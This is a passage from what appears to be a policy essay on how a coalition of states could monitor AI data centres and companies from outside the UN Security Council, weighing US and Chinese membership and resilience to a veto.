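A coalition would have no right to enter anyone else's data centres, so it would have to rely on intelligence, public data and whatever companies chose to disclose. Its membership would matter even more than the North Korea team's. If the United States joined and China didn't, the coalition would look like a tool of US competition with China, and it would probably examine American companies less closely than Chinese ones. If neither joined, it would lack much of the best information. If both joined, it could be very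 useful, but either could severely weaken it by leaving.

States that had agreed on methods and exchanged data before a veto could continue monitoring the next day, instead of taking 13 months to produce a first report. They could start while a Council panel or treaty body was still working, and keep copies of that body's evidence where the rules allowed. A permanent member would then have less to gain from closing the official monitor, because the monitoring would not stop.
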